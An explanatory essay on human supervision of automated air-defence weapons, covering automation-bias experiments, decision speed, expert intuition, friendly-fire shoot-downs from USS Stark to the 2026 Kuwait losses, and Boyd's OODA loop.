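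When the danger is an incoming missile, an alarm can compensate for a supervisor's fading attention, because the radar detects the missile and the computer can sound a buzzer. But an alarm can't warn the supervisor that the computer has misidentified something. If the computer classifies a friendly aircraft as a missile, it sounds the usual alarm, and the supervisor has to notice that this one, unlike all the previous ones, is false. Such errors are rare, so it is hard to stay alert for them.

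### Automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough. It leads to errors of omission, when a person fails to act because the machine gave no warning, and errors of commission, when a person follows the machine's bad advice. Most experiments study errors of commission, which are easier to set up.

One of the few studies that used a weapon-control task comes from the design of the Tactical Tomahawk, a cruise missile that operators can redirect in flight. In *The Decision Ladder as an Automation Planning Tool*, Cummings and Guerlain gave 64 engineering students about an hour and a half of training, then asked them to use a printed table of missiles and targets to choose which missile to send to a newly discovered target. Each student did the task twice, once with the table alone and once with symbols that ranked the computer's three preferred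 missiles. For half of the students, the computer's first choice was wrong because it could not take an intelligence report into account.

The students decided significantly faster with the computer's ranking, but overall they were not significantly more accurate. They usually chose correctly when the ranking was right and made more mistakes when it conflicted with the intelligence report. Students given bad advice decided as quickly as those given good advice, so the conflict does not seem to have made them stop and think. Cummings and Guerlain acknowledge that their test does not establish cause and effect. The students with the bad ranking also had an extra report to consider, so some of their mistakes may have come from the harder problem. Even so, because of this result, the next prototype listed the missiles that could reach the target but did not recommend one.

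*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) reports a much larger experiment, a survey of about 9,000 adults in nine countries. Participants saw a picture of an aeroplane and had 10 or 7 seconds to decide from the shape of its wings and tail whether it was friendly or hostile. In most rounds they then received advice, supposedly from an AI system or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The researchers randomised whether the advice was right and whether the adviser had completed "extensive testing and training" or was still undergoing it.

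Participants changed their answer in 23 per cent of the rounds with advice. When the advice came from AI, the rate was about 20 per cent for people with the least knowledge and experience of AI, 25 per cent for those with a moderate amount, and 16 per cent for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn interpret this as a case of a little knowledge of AI being dangerous. Participants also switched more often in the harder rounds, but these rounds had both less time and a more obscured picture, so it is impossible to tell how much of the effect was due to time.

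A bigger doubt is that the participants had little skill at the task. In the practice rounds, which had no time limit, they identified on average 2.65 out of 5 aircraft correctly, when guessing would have given 2.5. Someone who is close to guessing has good reason to listen to an adviser who claims to know better, so the participants' changed answers are weak evidence of how a trained operator would behave.

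In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, in May 2025. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. The cadets got 77 per cent of the practice aircraft right, against 52 per cent for the comparison group. In the easier rounds with AI advice, the cadets switched to a wrong answer on the AI's recommendation in 3.9 per cent of trials, against 9.0 per cent for the comparison group. Those percentages include trials in which the advice was right. For wrong advice alone, after adjusting for age, sex, practice scores and attitudes to AI, the researchers estimated rates of 8.3 per cent for the cadets and 18.2 per cent for the comparison group.

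The cadets were also nearly twice as likely to change their answer for a well-tested adviser as for one still in testing, and whether the adviser was human made almost no difference. This is how people should judge a machine. The cadets' judgement may come from their training, though Kahn and colleagues say they cannot prove that. The cadets were volunteers, knew more about AI than the comparison group, and took the test three years later.

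A second finding by Kahn and colleagues is less reliable. They report that both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45 per cent of trials, and conclude that people distrust good advice far more often than they accept bad advice. But the 236 cadets each had five easier rounds, and about 44 per cent of those rounds came with AI advice, which makes roughly 519 trials. The analysis counts 516, so it appears to include trials in which the AI agreed with the cadet's first answer. Cadets who kept a correct answer that the AI had confirmed did not reject its advice, so the true rate of distrust could be very different.

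### When accepting the machine's answer is reasonable

Accepting a machine's answer is not always a sign of bias. Suppose a computer classifies 99 per cent of tracks correctly as friendly or hostile, a hurried operator manages 80 per cent, and their mistakes are independent. Out of 10,000 tracks, they would disagree on 2,060, and the computer would be right on 1,980 of those and the operator on 80, or about 4 per cent. An operator who overrode the computer at every disagreement would therefore introduce almost 25 mistakes for each one prevented.

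With these numbers, an operator who trusts the computer gets better results than one who trusts their own eyes, but adds nothing as a safeguard. The operator is useful when they know something the computer doesn't, for example that a friendly helicopter is due back from that direction. The students in the Tomahawk experiment had this kind of information, but more of them chose wrongly when the computer's ranking conflicted with it.

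The decision to fire also depends on how bad each mistake would be. If shooting down a friendly aircraft is much worse than letting a threat through, a 4 per cent chance that the aircraft is friendly may justify holding fire. A ship's crew facing what looks like a missile can't assume that, because they may lose the ship if they let it through.

A more reliable machine is harder to supervise. A 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which Kahn and colleagues cite, found that people made significantly more automation-bias errors with a constantly accurate aid than with one whose accuracy varied. Most experiments therefore probably understate the problem for weapons. Horowitz and Kahn randomised whether their AI was right or wrong, whereas the operator of a real air-defence system may see it identify tracks correctly for months before it makes a serious mistake.

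### Speed against accuracy

People who decide faster make more mistakes, because they decide on less evidence. For example, if an operator can tell a friendly aircraft from a hostile one 70 per cent of the time after a two-second look, taking three looks and going with the majority raises that to 78 per cent, and taking five raises it to 84 per cent. Going from two seconds to six therefore improves accuracy more than going from six to ten.

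This calculation treats each look as new evidence. If the operator reads the same wrong label three times, the extra looks make the operator more confident but no more accurate. More time helps only if it brings new information, such as a second radar's track, a reply on the radio or a change in the aircraft's course.

An operator who has no time to gather more evidence can still choose which mistake to risk. Firing on weak evidence will mean missing fewer missiles but hitting more friendly aircraft, and waiting for strong evidence will have the opposite effect. If the operator is still undecided when time runs out, the weapon's mode determines whether it fires.

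The computer's ranking made the Tomahawk students faster but not reliably more accurate. Drivers given more time to take over do so more slowly but better, according to one of the reviews that Zhang and colleagues summarise. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, 2025) describes the same relationship. A driver who takes three seconds instead of two may have used the extra second to check the mirror.

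### When experts decide well in seconds

The strongest counter-evidence comes from people who make good decisions quickly for a living. In the 1980s the American psychologist Gary Klein and his colleagues interviewed experienced fire commanders about difficult incidents. In most cases, the commanders said they had recognised the type of fire and known what to do without comparing options. The researchers had expected them to compare at least two.

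Klein called this recognition-primed decision making. The expert matches the situation to a familiar pattern, and from that knows which cues to watch, what to expect next and what course of action usually works. If there is time, the expert imagines carrying out the action, changes it if a problem appears, and turns to another only if it can't be made to work. Because the expert considers one option at a time, the process can be very fast. Later interviews with officers of Aegis ships gave a similar picture. The officers spent most of their effort working out what was happening, and once they had decided that, the response usually followed.

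Interviews can show how experts believe they decide, but they are a poor measure of how often the experts are right. In 2009 Klein wrote an article with Daniel Kahneman, the psychologist best known for his research on errors of intuition. They agreed that expert intuition is reliable when the environment is regular enough to contain valid cues and the person has had long practice with feedback on the results.

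A ballistic missile descending towards a ship meets the first condition reasonably well, because it is fast, follows a predictable path, and behaves like few friendly objects. Crews can practise the response in simulators until it becomes routine, which fits the "pre-planned responses" that the captain of USS Carney described. Recognition is much less reliable for a friendly jet with a broken transponder on an unexpected course. The jet may match the cues the crew has learned to associate with a threat, and hardly any operators have seen enough real examples to learn the difference. An operator can then reach the wrong answer as quickly and confidently as the right one.

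Exercises could supply some of the missing experience if they included friendly aircraft that look hostile. When nearly every track in training turns out to be an enemy, the crew learns to recognise enemies but gets little practice at holding fire.

### What better displays can do

The US Navy tried to improve decisions like these after the cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. Its research programme on Tactical Decision Making Under Stress, or TADMUS, studied how officers in a combat information centre judge unknown aircraft, then designed displays and training based on the findings. One display plotted an aircraft's recent speed, height and range, so that an officer could see at a glance whether it was climbing or descending. Another listed the evidence for and against the aircraft being a threat. Experienced officers tested the displays in simulated encounters, working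 in pairs as captain and tactical action officer. They understood the situation better with the new displays and handled it more effectively.

Showing an officer the evidence on both sides counters automation bias because it includes the facts that don't fit the computer's classification, but the officer needs time to read it. The simulated encounters lasted minutes, so officers could send warnings to an approaching unidentified aircraft and watch for a reply. A sea-skimming missile travelling at 800 metres per second leaves no time for that, and reading a list of arguments may take longer than the officer has to decide.

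Cummings and Guerlain describe an experiment by Sarter and Schroeder that shows why the type of display matters. Pilots had to deal with ice on their aircraft, some of them with computer advice. Those with advice did better than those without it when the advice was accurate, and worse when it was wrong. Sarter and Schroeder concluded that unless an aid is perfectly reliable, it should show the state of the aircraft and leave the choice of action to the pilot.

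Following that advice slows the operator, which matters for weapons that must fire within seconds. The pilot who gets only information has to work out what to do without help, and the Tomahawk students were slower without the computer's ranking. A display without a recommendation suits an unknown aircraft ten minutes away, but when several missiles are a few seconds from the ship, an operator who has to work out the right response from raw information may not finish in time.

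### From drivers and students to weapon crews

Weapon crews have advantages over the people in these experiments. They train for the event, usually know when an attack is likely, and aren't reading a phone when the alarm sounds. The driving studies suggest that all of this helps. Previous experience of a takeover saved a second, and being able to anticipate one saved about half a second. A practised sailor should therefore press the override faster than the average driver would.

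But the judgement an operator must make before pressing the button is harder than the driver's. A driver who looks up and sees a stationary lorry knows at once what it is. An operator sees a symbol that a computer has placed on a screen and often has to decide whether it is right, when an enemy may be trying to make it wrong. No one in the driving studies had to decide whether the obstacle was a friend, so their take-over times are best read as a minimum for a veto that requires any identification.

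Training probably reduces automation bias without eliminating it. The West Point results suggest this, but the cadets were looking at pictures, with no danger to anyone and no crew around them. CSET's *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, from a research centre at Georgetown University, concludes from aviation that interface design contributes to automation bias even among highly trained users such as pilots.

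Most of the experiments also tested people one at a time, while a warship's officers work as a team. A colleague may catch a mistake, but asking and answering takes several seconds. The check is weaker when everyone reads the same track from the same computer, because people who have all seen the label "hostile" do not form independent opinions.

A supervisor also needs more than time. In *Context Appropriate Human Involvement Across the AI System Lifecycle*, Boardman and McNeish, of the British government's defence laboratory, list time alongside an understanding of the situation and of the system, and the ability to change what the system does. They accept that point defence, such as a ship's last-ditch gun, may require responses too fast for anyone to supervise in real time. The experiments suggest that a veto could be more useful in slower engagements, especially if the operator has practised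 the case and has information the computer lacks. None of the experiments ran what would be the hardest test, in which a trained crew at its own consoles sees the system perform correctly for weeks before it misidentifies a single friendly aircraft.

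## What the shoot-downs and missed attacks show

Crews in combat have faced something close to that test, and several have failed it. In the best-known cases since 1987, air defenders shot down two airliners and six friendly military jets, and two warships were hit by missiles without firing at them. Official inquiries into most of these events are the best evidence available, although the armed forces involved usually investigated themselves and published only part of what they found.

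### Two ships that did not fire

On the evening of 17 May 1987, during the Iran-Iraq War, the American frigate USS Stark was patrolling the Persian Gulf. The crew tracked an approaching Iraqi jet for several minutes and asked the pilot by radio to identify himself. The pilot then fired two Exocet anti-ship missiles. The first was fired from a little over 20 nautical miles away and took about two minutes to reach the ship. The crew understood what was happening only when a lookout saw a missile seconds before it struck, and 37 sailors died.

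Stark carried a Phalanx gun that could have run the whole engagement by itself, but the crew had left it on standby. Rear Admiral Grant Sharp, who led the Navy's inquiry, blamed the captain and his watch officers for not using the defences they had, and found that their rules of engagement allowed them to defend the ship. The officers hadn't expected an attack because Iraqi jets regularly flew down the Gulf to hunt Iranian tankers and had left American warships alone.

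On 14 July 2006, two days into the war with Hezbollah, a missile fired from the Lebanese coast hit the Israeli corvette INS Hanit about ten nautical miles off Beirut and killed four sailors. A missile just below the speed of sound covers that distance in about a minute. The crew had not activated the ship's Phalanx or defensive missiles because the Israeli navy did not believe that Hezbollah had an anti-ship missile. The navy released little of its inquiry. According to Israeli press accounts, some intelligence officers had suspected that Hezbollah might have such a missile, but no usable warning reached the ship.

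The crews in these attacks had a minute or two to respond, which is enough for a Phalanx and would have been tight but workable for a prepared officer. The decision that mattered came earlier, when somebody judged an attack so unlikely that the gun could stay off. Nobody can say whether the gun would have hit the missiles, and leaving it in automatic mode in the Gulf in 1987 would have put airliners and friendly aircraft overhead at some risk.

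### Iran Air 655

After the attack on USS Stark, American captains in the Gulf knew that waiting to fire could be dangerous. On 3 July 1988, the cruiser USS Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats when Iran Air Flight 655, an Airbus on a routine trip to Dubai, took off from Bandar Abbas, an airfield that civil and military aircraft shared. Captain Will Rogers III decided to fire within about seven minutes, according to *Focus on Aegis Electronic System*, an early account in the Los Angeles Times. His two missiles hit the airliner eight nautical miles from the ship and killed all 290 people on board, according to *Reconstructing Combat Decisions*, a later study of the inquiries.

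Rogers was in the loop. The ship fired on his order, which he gave because his crew told him that a fighter was diving towards them. Rear Admiral William Fogarty led the official inquiry, published as the U.S. Department of Defense's *Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988). He concluded that the crew had misread the Aegis computers' data on the aircraft's altitude, speed and bearing, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Pentagon Clears Vincennes' Crew*.

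The crew's beliefs about the aircraft differed widely from the data. The Pentagon first announced that the aircraft was diving at more than 500 miles per hour outside the normal air corridor. Fogarty found that it was climbing at 400 to 475 miles per hour inside the corridor, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate*.

The belief that the airliner was a fighter began with an IFF reply. Shortly after the airliner took off, the ship received a reply in Mode II, a military code, most likely from an F-14 fighter still on the ground at Bandar Abbas, and an operator assigned it to the airliner. Aegis also picked up the airliner's civilian code, but the officer in charge of air defence kept the military identification because Iranian military aircraft were known to send both codes, according to the Naval History and Heritage Command's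 *The Fog of War*.

Nobody has fully explained why the crew reported a climbing aircraft as descending. The consoles showed altitude as a number, so an operator had to compare successive readings to see whether the aircraft was climbing or descending. *The Vincennes Incident* explores another possibility, that the crew confused the computer's track number for Flight 655 with another aircraft's. A sailor who typed in the wrong number would then have read out a correct altitude for the wrong plane. Fogarty thought that stress, fixation on the task and an unconscious distortion of the data may have played a major part.

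Commander David Carlson, who followed the same aircraft from the combat information centre of the frigate USS Sides, reached a different conclusion. He later wrote that he had judged it no threat, even though Vincennes had labelled it an F-14. But he wasn't responsible for Vincennes, and he wasn't in a gun battle.

Time summed up the leaked parts of the findings in the headline *Blaming Men Not Machines*. The Pentagon nevertheless decided to change the Aegis displays and give operators psychological tests, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Iran Airbus Crash Tied to U.S. Errors*. The Pentagon disciplined nobody, and the Defense Secretary had the one administrative censure withdrawn. A display that makes it hard to see that an aircraft is climbing is part of the machine, so the verdict of human error holds only if "the machine" means just the radar and computer.

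### The Patriot shoot-downs of 2003

In the first days of the invasion of Iraq, a Patriot battery in Kuwait shot down a British Tornado returning to base, killing both crew members. The Patriot system had classified the jet as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. Hawley notes that the rules of engagement allowed a battery to fire at such a missile in self-defence.

The British Ministry of Defence's own inquiry, published in 2004, found that the Patriot crew had about a minute to decide whether to fire. The Tornado's IFF sent no reply, probably because it had lost power. The battery lacked its full communications equipment, so the crew could not see the wider air picture. Patriot's criteria for recognising an anti-radiation missile were broad enough to cover many types from around the world, including some that Iraq was unlikely to use, and the descending Tornado met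 them. The crew had trained on generic threats and had little practice at spotting false alarms.

It is unclear who decided to fire. According to the British inquiry, the crew chose to engage. Hawley treats the automatic mode as central to both shoot-downs, and his remark that commanders kept it on after the Tornado was shot down implies that it was already on. The two accounts are compatible if the crew had a minute to stop the shot and saw no reason to.

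In the second case, on 2 April, Patriot shot down a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot. Electromagnetic interference between radars had produced a false track, which Patriot reported as a ballistic missile. The battalion's tactical director, who supervised several batteries, told them to bring their launchers to ready. He only wanted them prepared, but the batteries were in automatic mode, so the first available launcher fired. Patriot's newest missile switches on its own seeker as it nears the target, and with no ballistic missile there, the seeker found the F/A-18.

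An Army board recommended reprimanding the tactical director for not aborting the missile in flight. Hawley calls this hindsight bias and says the crews in both cases did what they were trained to do. He doubts that the launch crew knew they had hit an aircraft. A veto existed, but nobody who believes a ballistic missile is coming has a reason to use it.

### Hawley's diagnosis of Patriot

During the 1991 Gulf War, Patriot crews used automatic mode against Iraqi Scud missiles, and soldiers told stories of near misses with friendly aircraft. Hawley argues that because no friendly aircraft was lost, the Army became complacent and trusted the automatic mode too much. In a 1992 working paper, he set out the research on people and automation and urged caution, without effect. After the 2003 shoot-downs, a senior warrant officer on the Army's investigating team told him that the paper had predicted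 everything that happened.

Hawley became involved in the case when Major General Michael Vane, who commanded the Army's air defence centre, asked how to keep crews vigilant through "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Hawley's answer is that crews stop checking a system that is usually right, and the minute of panic is their scramble to catch up. He considers it unrealistic to expect sustained vigilance from anyone.

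The Army's training made this worse. After 1991 it reduced both the experience of its crews and the instruction they received. Courses aimed to certify soldiers for the duty rota, using rote drills in which following the procedure counted as success. Soldiers trained this way can handle few situations beyond those in the drills. Hawley calls such crews "brittle", the word engineers use for software that fails outside its expected conditions. The crew and the computer then tend to fail together in unusual situations. In his view, an automated system with a badly trained crew is fully automated in practice.

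Nobody had designed the supervisor's job either. For about twenty years American policy required "positive human control" over air and missile defences, but no one defined it. Developers and commanders felt they had met the requirement if there was "a warm body" at the console. Engineers automated what they could and left the remaining tasks to operators. Those tasks did not add up to a coherent job, as the 2003 order to ready the launchers showed.

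The Army responded by accepting that Patriot can be wrong, adding another layer of oversight to the decision to fire, and teaching crews how to question the computer's classification. But Hawley wrote in 2017 that training courses were hardly longer, soldiers still moved on before they became expert, and crews in operational tests still made mistakes like those of 2003 when something unexpected happened.

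Hawley's account calls for some care because it is partly the personal story of a man whose advice the Army had ignored. But it has outside support. In 2005 the Defense Science Board, a panel that advises the Pentagon, reported that Patriot's operation had been largely automatic and that crews had learned to trust the software. Hawley's account is also much more credible because he wrote his warning eleven years before the war, although he concedes that specialists like him can predict the kinds of error far better than how many will occur or when.

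The diagnosis fits the F/A-18 shoot-down better than the Tornado one. In the F/A-18 case, a sceptical and well-trained crew might have asked why only one radar showed a ballistic missile. The crew that shot down the Tornado had a minute to act, with no IFF reply and no link to the wider air picture, so it is less clear how better supervision would have helped. Hawley does not oppose automation, and he warns that operators can also do harm if they distrust the machine and hold it back during a heavy attack.

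### Ukraine International Airlines 752

Early on 8 January 2020, Iran fired ballistic missiles at bases in Iraq that housed American troops, then waited for retaliation. Its air defences around Tehran were on alert, but the airport stayed open. Shortly after six in the morning, a Revolutionary Guard unit shot down a Ukrainian airliner that had just taken off, killing all 176 people on board. The unit used a Tor-M1, a short-range missile system that carries its radar and missiles on one vehicle.

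In its final report of March 2021, Iran's civil aviation authority traced the mistake to the crew's failure to realign the Tor with north after moving it. This put its bearings out by more than 100 degrees, so an airliner climbing away from the airport appeared to be coming in from the south-west. The operator tried to report the target to his command centre, but the message did not get through, and he fired without the approval his orders required. By the authority's timeline, he fired about 45 seconds after he detected the aircraft and launched a second missile half a minute later.

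The commander of the Guards' aerospace force had said in January 2020 that the operator mistook the airliner for a cruise missile and had only ten seconds to decide. The later timeline is hard to reconcile with this, unless the ten seconds began after the attempt to reach the command centre. Iran's report also came from a civilian body that depended on the military for its facts. A Canadian forensic team concluded in June 2021 that the report left much unexplained. The team found no evidence of a premeditated attack, but it held both the crew and senior officials responsible, the officials particularly for leaving the airspace open.

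The Iranian rules required a human in the loop and a second person above him. Neither prevented the shoot-down, because the operator relied on an incorrect display and the second person never heard from him.

### USS Gettysburg

In the early hours of 22 December 2024, the American cruiser USS Gettysburg fired a missile at each of two F/A-18 Super Hornets returning to land on the carrier Harry S. Truman in the Red Sea. Gettysburg was in charge of the carrier's air defence, and Houthi drones and missiles had recently attacked the group. The first jet's crew ejected just before the missile hit. The second jet's pilot lit his afterburners and asked his crewmate to wait one more second before ejecting, and the missile passed one or two plane lengths behind them, according to TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet*.

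The crew had mistaken the jets for anti-ship cruise missiles. According to Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025), they believed all friendly aircraft had already landed, and their displays showed the two Super Hornets as "unknown" instead of "friendly". Both systems that should have corrected this had been failing for weeks. Link 16, the network through which ships and aircraft share their positions, had been down for about three hours that evening. IFF had failed intermittently, and the sailors on watch didn't know it wasn't working. The ship had also reduced its radar coverage so its helicopter could land, and restored it only shortly before the engagements.

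The Navy's investigators nevertheless put most of the blame on the captain, whose decision to fire was "neither reasonable nor prudent", according to Breaking Defense's *Navy blames crew, training for losing F-18s, other mishaps* (2025). They found that he had low situational awareness, that his team could not help him regain it, and that the crew relied too much on information from the ship's technology. U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025) also cites a lack of joint training and of "forceful backup", the Navy's term for subordinates speaking up. Gettysburg had spent only seven of the previous 45 days with the carrier group.

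Published accounts of the investigation do not record how many seconds the captain had, but they do record how long the group took to react afterwards. At 11:25 p.m. Greenwich time, the carrier group's lawyer noticed friendly symbols on what the crew had called a cruise missile. Someone then said over the radio, "Stop shooting at us." For almost five minutes, the officer responsible for the group's battle watch gave no order to cease fire, although these officers had the time and information for a veto.

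Kevin Eyer, a retired captain who had commanded three Aegis cruisers, wrote an unofficial account before the Navy released its own. In Station HYPO's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears a Crown*, he says that the ship's missile system automatically queries a target before firing and will not fire if it gets a valid Mode 5 reply. He believes that known software faults held up those replies and other identification messages that night. He also writes that one operator identified the jet from its radar emissions but reported this by pressing a button instead of speaking, and that someone on the carrier said over the radio that the jet was friendly, but too quietly to be noticed.

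Eyer relied on informants, and the public version of the Navy's report is too heavily redacted to confirm the details. But Navy officials told reporters that they had found an IFF software problem across the fleet and had spent more than $55 million since the incident addressing faults in Aegis, which supports the core of his account. If he is right, a working automatic safeguard would have saved the jet, and the captain's judgement also failed.

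### The F-15Es over Kuwait

On 2 March 2026, the third day of the American war with Iran, three US Air Force F-15E fighters went down over Kuwait, and all six crew members ejected safely. CENTCOM announced the same day, in *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe* (2026), that Kuwaiti air defences had shot the fighters down by mistake during attacks by Iranian aircraft, missiles and drones. Jennings (2026) pointed out in *Iran conflict 2026* that neither CENTCOM nor Kuwait had named the unit that fired.

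Within two days, press reports suggested that a Kuwaiti fighter had shot down the F-15Es, although many readers had taken "air defences" to mean a missile battery. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Aircraft Suspected of Shooting Down US F-15s* cites people familiar with the incident, who suspected at least one Kuwaiti fighter and said that fire from the ground was no longer the leading theory. The Aviationist's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Allegedly Involved in F-15E Friendly Fire Incident* (2026) relays a similar report from the Wall Street Journal, which had three sources. AVweb's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Suspected in Downing of Three U.S. F-15Es* reports that a single pilot responding to Iranian drones may have fired three air-to-air missiles.

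A former fighter pilot told Air & Space Forces Magazine that the crews' survival suggested their jets were hit by small heat-seeking missiles fired from behind. The mistake puzzled him, because a pilot who gets no friendly IFF reply is supposed to look at the other aircraft before firing. It is unknown whether the F-15Es had their IFF on. An Iranian drone had killed six American soldiers in Kuwait the day before, so the defenders were tense.

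The investigation has apparently produced no public finding on who fired or why. The Congressional Research Service does count the three jets as losses to friendly fire, according to a late-September article, *Três F-15E dos EUA foram destruídos por fogo amigo* (Valduga, 2026).

Three days after the losses, New Lines Magazine's *A 'Friendly Fire' Incident in Kuwait Points to the Peril of AI* (2026) connected them to the dispute over fully automated weapons. If, as the press reported, a human pilot chose to fire three times, the case is poor evidence about automation. If a battery fired instead, nobody outside the investigation knows which mode it was in. Until somebody publishes the investigation's findings, neither side of the debate can cite the Kuwait losses as support.

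### Who decided

| Case | Time available | What the machine reported | Who decided | Main cause, according to inquiries or press |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| USS Stark, 1987 | About 2 minutes of missile flight | An approaching jet | Nobody; gun on standby | Officers did not use their defences |
| Iran Air 655, 1988 | About 7 minutes | A climbing aircraft with a civilian code | The captain | Crew misread the data under stress |
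| British Tornado, 2003 | About 1 minute | An anti-radiation missile | The crew, probably by not stopping an automatic shot | Wrong classification, no IFF reply, isolated battery |
| US F/A-18, 2003 | Not published | A ballistic missile that did not exist | The computer, once an officer had readied the launchers | False track, undue trust |
| INS Hanit, 2006 | About 1 minute | Not published | Nobody; defences not activated | Navy did not expect such a missile |
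| Flight 752, 2020 | About 45 seconds | An aircraft on a false bearing | The operator, without approval | Misaligned vehicle, failed message |
| USS Gettysburg, 2024 | Not published | "Unknown" contacts | The captain | Low awareness, faulty IFF and data link, little joint training |
| US F-15Es, 2026 | Not published | Not published | Reportedly a fighter pilot | No public finding |

A human in the loop does not guarantee that a weapon hits the right target. The captains of Vincennes and Gettysburg and the Tor operator each decided to fire at a specific aircraft, and each was wrong. The shoot-down of Iran Air 655 killed the most people and had the longest known decision time. More time would have helped in that case only if someone had used it to recheck the aircraft's altitude.

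Automation is a better explanation for some of these errors than for others. It best explains the 2003 F/A-18 shoot-down, in which the computer generated a false target and launched the missile. In the Tornado case, the computer misclassified the aircraft and the crew accepted the classification, much as the automation-bias experiments would predict. But the Aegis computers tracked Flight 655 correctly, and the Tor displayed a false bearing because people had set it up badly. Stark and Hanit were hit while their automatic defences were switched off.

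Dividing the blame between human and machine also hides that, in several cases, the right answer was available nearby but did not reach the person deciding. Carlson, aboard Sides, doubted that the aircraft was a threat. According to Eyer, people on the carrier knew that Gettysburg's targets were friendly. Tehran's air traffic controllers had just cleared the Ukrainian airliner for take-off. The Patriot battery could not contact the headquarters, which knew the Tornado's movements. In these cases, a working radio link might have saved the aircraft, while another person looking at the same display would probably have helped little.

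### Counting mistakes without counting successes

These cases do not give an error rate for people or machines, because inquiries begin only after something has gone wrong. When an operator recognises a false alarm and holds fire, there is no public report. Published accounts do mention that Gettysburg's crew also targeted a third Super Hornet and did not fire at it, but they do not explain why. Successful automatic engagements are just as poorly recorded.

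The Patriot's error rate in 2003 depends on what is counted. Hawley writes that two of its eleven engagements were against friendly aircraft. That is 18 per cent, which indicates how far a Patriot launch could be trusted once it happened. The Defense Science Board pointed instead to some 41,000 coalition sorties and up to 60 Patriot batteries, and estimated that the batteries had had millions of chances to observe a friendly aircraft. Two losses in 41,000 sorties is about one in 20,000, which measures the danger to a pilot on one flight.

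Counting the eight cases also can't show whether people or computers are more reliable. A person made the decision in at least three cases, and a computer made it most clearly in one. But crews approve most engagements by hand, so human mistakes would outnumber automatic ones even if people were more reliable. Houthi forces had tried to attack US Navy ships more than 200 times before the Gettysburg incident, and hardly anything is public about which mode the ships used each time.

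If a weapon fired automatically 100 times without hitting a friendly aircraft, its true error rate could still be 3 per cent. A weapon with that error rate has about a one in twenty chance of completing 100 engagements without a mistake.

Publishing every engagement would help, but totals alone would not allow a fair comparison of automatic and human control, because crews use them in different conditions. They tend to choose automatic mode when a heavy, fast attack leaves little time, and to keep the decision for themselves when many friendly aircraft make identification hard. An analyst would also need to know how many friendly aircraft were within range each time, how long the crew had, and whether IFF and the data links were working. Fogarty's inquiry showed that Aegis ships record much of this, but navies rarely release it.

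## What Boyd meant by the OODA loop

In several of the shoot-downs, crews acted quickly on a wrong idea of what was in front of them. John Boyd (1927–1997), an American fighter pilot who became a theorist of war, came to regard a combatant's idea of the situation as the most important thing in a fight. His OODA loop models action in conflict as observing, orienting, deciding and acting. Boyd wanted speed mainly to confuse the opponent. Many people know the loop as a rule that whoever gets through the four steps faster wins, and Boyd did say things close to that, especially in his early talks.

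Establishing what Boyd meant takes some work because he published almost nothing. He presented his ideas in more than 1,500 briefings and changed the slides as he went. According to the website Slightly East of New, he kept revising some of them long after the last dated version.

### From Korea to "Patterns of Conflict"

Boyd flew the F-86 Sabre in the last months of the Korean War. By the official count, Sabres shot down ten Soviet-built MiG-15s for every Sabre lost. This puzzled him, because the MiG climbed and accelerated better and in many conditions turned better. According to Robinson's *The Korean War and the OODA Loop*, Boyd concluded that the Sabre's bubble canopy gave its pilot a better view and its hydraulic controls let him change manoeuvres more quickly. The Sabre pilot could therefore see and answer his opponent's moves sooner, until the MiG pilot could no longer keep up.

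Boyd said he got the loop from flight tests of two prototype fighters, the YF-16 and the YF-17. He was disputing a claim that it came from Korea, which Rodger Spiller, of the US Army's staff college, had made in the early 1980s. *Snowmobiles and Grand Ideals* (Brown and Osinga, 2025) explains that a mathematical method Boyd had developed for comparing how well fighters manoeuvre predicted a close contest, so he was surprised when the YF-16 won easily. He concluded that it could switch between manoeuvres faster, and he called such switches "fast transients".

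"Patterns of Conflict", the longest briefing in Boyd's *A Discourse on Winning and Losing* (2018), extends this from aircraft to war in general. Boyd wrote that to win, a side should operate at a faster tempo than its adversary "or, better yet, get inside" the adversary's cycle of observation, orientation, decision and action. He reasoned that people facing rapidly changing activity become confused because they can't form a mental picture that matches it.

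Boyd seems to have added orientation to the loop late. Robinson reports that in a 1978 version of the briefing, Boyd still spoke of an "observation-decision-action loop". By the 1980s he was calling orientation the *Schwerpunkt*, a German military term for the focus of an effort.

### The sketch of 1995

Boyd's *The Essence of Winning & Losing* (1995), a set of five slides, contains the only OODA loop he drew. The four parts are in a row, but several arrows skip a part or run backwards. The full labels appear in Boyd's *Errata, A Discourse on Winning and Losing*, which the publisher issued after a printing error cut off the picture in the 2018 book.

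| Arrow | Where it runs |
|---|---|
| Feed forward | From observation to orientation, then to decision, then to action |
| Implicit guidance and control | From orientation back to observation, and from orientation directly to action |
| Feedback | From decision and from action back to observation |
| Unfolding interaction with the environment | From action, through its effects on the world, back to observation |

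*Observation* means taking in unfolding circumstances, outside information and the results of one's earlier actions. *Orientation* means interpreting these in light of experience, culture and new information. Boyd divided orientation into five elements, each connected to the others.

The first is genetic heritage, which would include the built-in tendency to freeze when threatened; Richards (2020) cites research on this in *Boyd's OODA Loop*. The second is cultural traditions, which for a weapon crew would include the habits and doctrine of its service. The third is previous experiences, such as those of the USS Stark's officers, who were used to harmless Iraqi jets. The fourth is new information.

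The fifth, "analyses and synthesis", is how people change the other four. They take existing ideas apart and combine the pieces into a new one. Boyd's favourite example was the snowmobile, which combines parts of earlier machines. He thought people who cannot do this are stuck with responses that suited the past and will fail when something unfamiliar happens.

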